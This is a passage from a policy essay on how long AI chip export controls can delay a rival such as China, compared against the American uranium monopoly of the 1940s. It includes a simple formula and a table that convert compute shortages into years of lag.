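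But an old chip loses only its share of total computing power. A working A100 from 2021 can still run every model it ran then, just as fast, and better software lets it run better ones. As everyone else's supply grows, a rival finds it harder to keep up, but it can still do everything it could before.

### Knowledge and customers

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium or enriched uranium. It contrasts technical knowledge, which people can copy indefinitely, with "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". That contrast fits poorly with the history of uranium, which turned out to be fairly plentiful and widespread. Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce because few countries have the plants to make them, and advanced chips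 are scarce for the same reason. The commentary's claim that the dominance of a few chip firms is temporary is better supported, since the published forecasts for Chinese EUV disagree mainly about when it will arrive.

Knowledge of how to build an AI model spreads much faster than knowledge of how to make a chip. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a country helping another to build a bomb has to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges or scientists, which intelligence agencies can notice. A finished AI model is a file that can be copied, which Sastry and colleagues count as a serious weakness in the uranium comparison. Someone with a bomb design still needs plutonium, but someone who obtains a model's weights can skip the training and needs far less computing power to run the model.

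Developers often publish their models' weights. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the leaders. Chinese companies' models are close too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for one. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, Alibaba 1,449 and DeepSeek 1,424. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would choose Anthropic's answer over Alibaba's about 58% of the time. Votes may understate the gap on long, difficult tasks that only the better model can finish.

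Someone who copies a model still needs chips to run it for millions of people, or to run thousands of AI agents all day. So the spread of models does much more to undermine controls meant to keep a capability from a small group than controls meant to limit how widely a large country can use it.

Chips also have far more civilian customers than uranium had. Before the war, the ceramics industry used about 140 tonnes of uranium oxide a year as a colouring, and there were few other buyers, so the Trust could take a mine's whole output without upsetting many people. Controls on AI chips affect companies in almost every industry, so exporters have more reason to lobby against them, and smugglers can hide their shipments in a large legal trade.

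Nuclear suppliers can also separate peaceful uses from military ones more easily than chip sellers can, because ordinary power stations don't need bomb-grade uranium. The United States can therefore offer a country nuclear fuel in return for a promise not to enrich uranium, and Klyman and Piliero report that it pursues such arrangements with nearly 50 countries. A chip seller can't make an equivalent offer, because the same chip can serve a drug company or a weapons laboratory.

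Customs officers can detect nuclear material at a border because it is radioactive, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they have no such way of detecting chips. Large data centres are easy to notice because they use so much power, but by then the chips have already arrived. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress in April 2026, would make companies verify that their chips stay in authorised places.

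### Software and the incentive to catch up

That bill prompted a critique from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, partly because of smuggling but mainly because developers can improve models without more computing power. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a very good model far more cheaply than its American competitors. The paper adds that countries also compete over how widely they use AI, often with smaller models.

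DeepSeek's success shows that a company can build a good model despite a shortage of chips, but not what it would have achieved with more. Chatham House concedes that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. American developers can also copy any method DeepSeek publishes and use it on more chips. The point about wide use partly supports the other side, since a country that uses AI everywhere needs many chips to run it.

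Controls also bring customers to the rival's own industry, an objection raised in AI Frontiers. Sastry and colleagues, who favour using computing power to govern AI, accept that American controls encourage a supply chain without American parts. Camba describes the same effect for minerals, and Chinese chipmakers' new willingness to test domestic machines suggests that it occurs with chips too. But the controls also deprive those chipmakers of good machines, so the net effect depends on how long substitutes take to develop. For now, China remains more vulnerable than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain, according to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

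### A hundred tons out of ten thousand

A near-monopoly of uranium could still leave a rival with enough for an atomic project. Groves assumed that any such project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons (about 91 tonnes) of uranium and thorium. By the beginning of 1947 the Manhattan District, the Army organisation that built the American bomb, had acquired about 9,100 tonnes of uranium oxide, just over two thirds of it from the Congo. At 85% uranium, the oxide contained about 7,700 tonnes of uranium. On Groves's assumption, a rival could therefore start with about 1.2% of what the Americans had.

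If those 9,100 tonnes had been 97% of all the oxide anyone could get (Groves's own 97% measured something narrower), the other 3% would have been about 280 tonnes, containing 240 tonnes of uranium. That is over two and a half times Groves's minimum, and more than the roughly 196 tonnes that the first two Soviet reactors needed.

The Americans would have needed 98.8% of the supply to leave a rival less than 100 tons, and nobody in 1945 could measure the world's uranium to within one percentage point.

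The plutonium for one Nagasaki-type bomb took about 24 tonnes of uranium, so the Americans had enough for about 320 bombs and the rival in this example would have had enough for ten. The Americans would still have been far ahead, but their lead would not have prevented the rival's first test.

### Turning a shortage into years

AI has no agreed equivalent of the 100 tons, but it is possible to convert a shortage of computing power into a rough delay. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's supply and the leader's supply multiplies by the same factor every year. The rival then has as much as the leader had at some earlier date. The lag is the time the leader took to grow tenfold:

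lag = ln(shortage ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the shortage ratio is 10. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The lag is therefore 2.30 ÷ 0.92, or about 2.5 years.

The same formula gives a different answer if the rival only wants to match one level of performance, because the answer then depends on how fast the cost of that performance falls. Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), also from Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04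 cents.

By one estimate, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 13-fold a year on average. At that rate, a rival that can afford only a tenth of today's cost would have to wait about 0.9 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 13) to reach the same score.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the rate.

| What is changing | Yearly rate | Lag from a tenfold shortage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5-fold growth | 2.5 years | Juniewicz and You |
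| World's total AI computing power | 3.3-fold growth | 1.9 years | Epoch AI |
| Cost of a fixed benchmark score, on average | 13-fold fall | 0.9 years | Roodman and Bye |
| The same, when a model first reaches the score | 75-fold fall | 0.5 years | Roodman and Bye |
| The same, two years later | 4.7-fold fall | 1.5 years | Roodman and Bye |

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that costs fell more slowly, by five- to tenfold a year, which gives a lag of 1.0 to 1.4 years. Chips' capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips, has grown faster than their processing speed. The growth rate in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* would make the lag in that capacity about 1.5 years.

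In the formula, the lag grows with the logarithm of the shortage, so tighter controls bring diminishing returns. The United States would have to turn a tenfold shortage into a hundredfold one to double the lag from 2.5 years to five. The lag is also shorter when the leader's computing power grows faster. In 2023, when sales of computing power grew about sixfold, a tenfold shortage amounted to a lag of only 1.3 years.

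At the growth rate for chip sales, the actual gap of roughly sevenfold between the United States and China since 2022 equals a lag of 2.1 years. At the rate for costs, it equals about nine months. American senators also cited a lag of up to nine months in AI models, but the match may be a coincidence because the formula leaves out a great deal.

The most important omission is the cost of training. Roodman and Bye measured what it costs to use a trained model. A rival that can't copy or download a suitable model has to train its own, and the cost of training may fall at a different rate.

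Prices are also an imperfect guide to the computing power a task needs. They fall when chips get cheaper or competition reduces profits, even if the software hasn't improved. As a reader of Roodman and Bye pointed out, investors have covered AI companies' losses, so customers may have paid less than the real cost. And a model can do well on a benchmark but badly at the work a government cares about.

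The chip calculation also has weaknesses. It assumes that the shortage ratio and the growth rate stay constant, and it treats a hundred thousand chips in one data centre as equal to the same number scattered across a country. It leaves out electricity, engineers and AI's contribution to research. If better models help their owners build the next ones sooner, a small lead could grow by itself.

### Fixed capabilities and relative position

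The 2.5-year result concerns how far the rival is behind a leader that keeps advancing. The 0.9-year result concerns a fixed capability, such as a model good enough to find serious flaws in other people's software. A rival that reaches that capability keeps it, even if the leader has something better by then.

AI Frontiers argues that nuclear weapons have a binary value, since a country either has them or doesn't, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. That is broadly right about the first bomb, but uranium also affected the two sides' relative position by determining how many more bombs each could build. Some AI capabilities, meanwhile, are dangerous as soon as a rival has them. The aim of a control therefore matters more than whether it covers ore or chips.

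Supporters and critics of controls largely agree that controls can delay a rival from getting a fixed capability but not prevent it. Sastry and colleagues think that as software and hardware improve, controls may affect when a country gets a capability but not whether it does, and they want societies to use the extra time to prepare. AI Frontiers likewise describes export controls as providing a window of time before competitors catch up. If the cost of a capability keeps falling, a control only postpones the date when the rival can afford it, even if nobody smuggles chips and every ally cooperates.

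A control meant to keep a rival behind can last longer, because the rival has to catch up with a leader who keeps advancing. If China had a tenth of the leader's computing power every year, it would still be 2.5 years behind in 2030 at the present growth rate. Camba means this kind of lead when he describes chip controls as renewing themselves. Klyman and Piliero also list advantages that don't level off as one of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons. A country with a tenth of the world's AI computing power is well behind, whereas a tenth of the world's uranium in 1947 would have filled the first two Soviet reactors about four times over.

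Camba and Chatham House can therefore both be right. Chinese companies can keep producing models that match American models from a year earlier, while lacking enough chips to catch up or serve as many users.

The distinction would matter less if one capability gave its first owner a lasting advantage. AI Frontiers says superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might do this, but considers the idea unproven. If it did, a nine-month delay could be decisive. Otherwise, how long the chip controls remain effective depends on whether governments are trying to stop China from reaching a fixed level of capability or from catching up.
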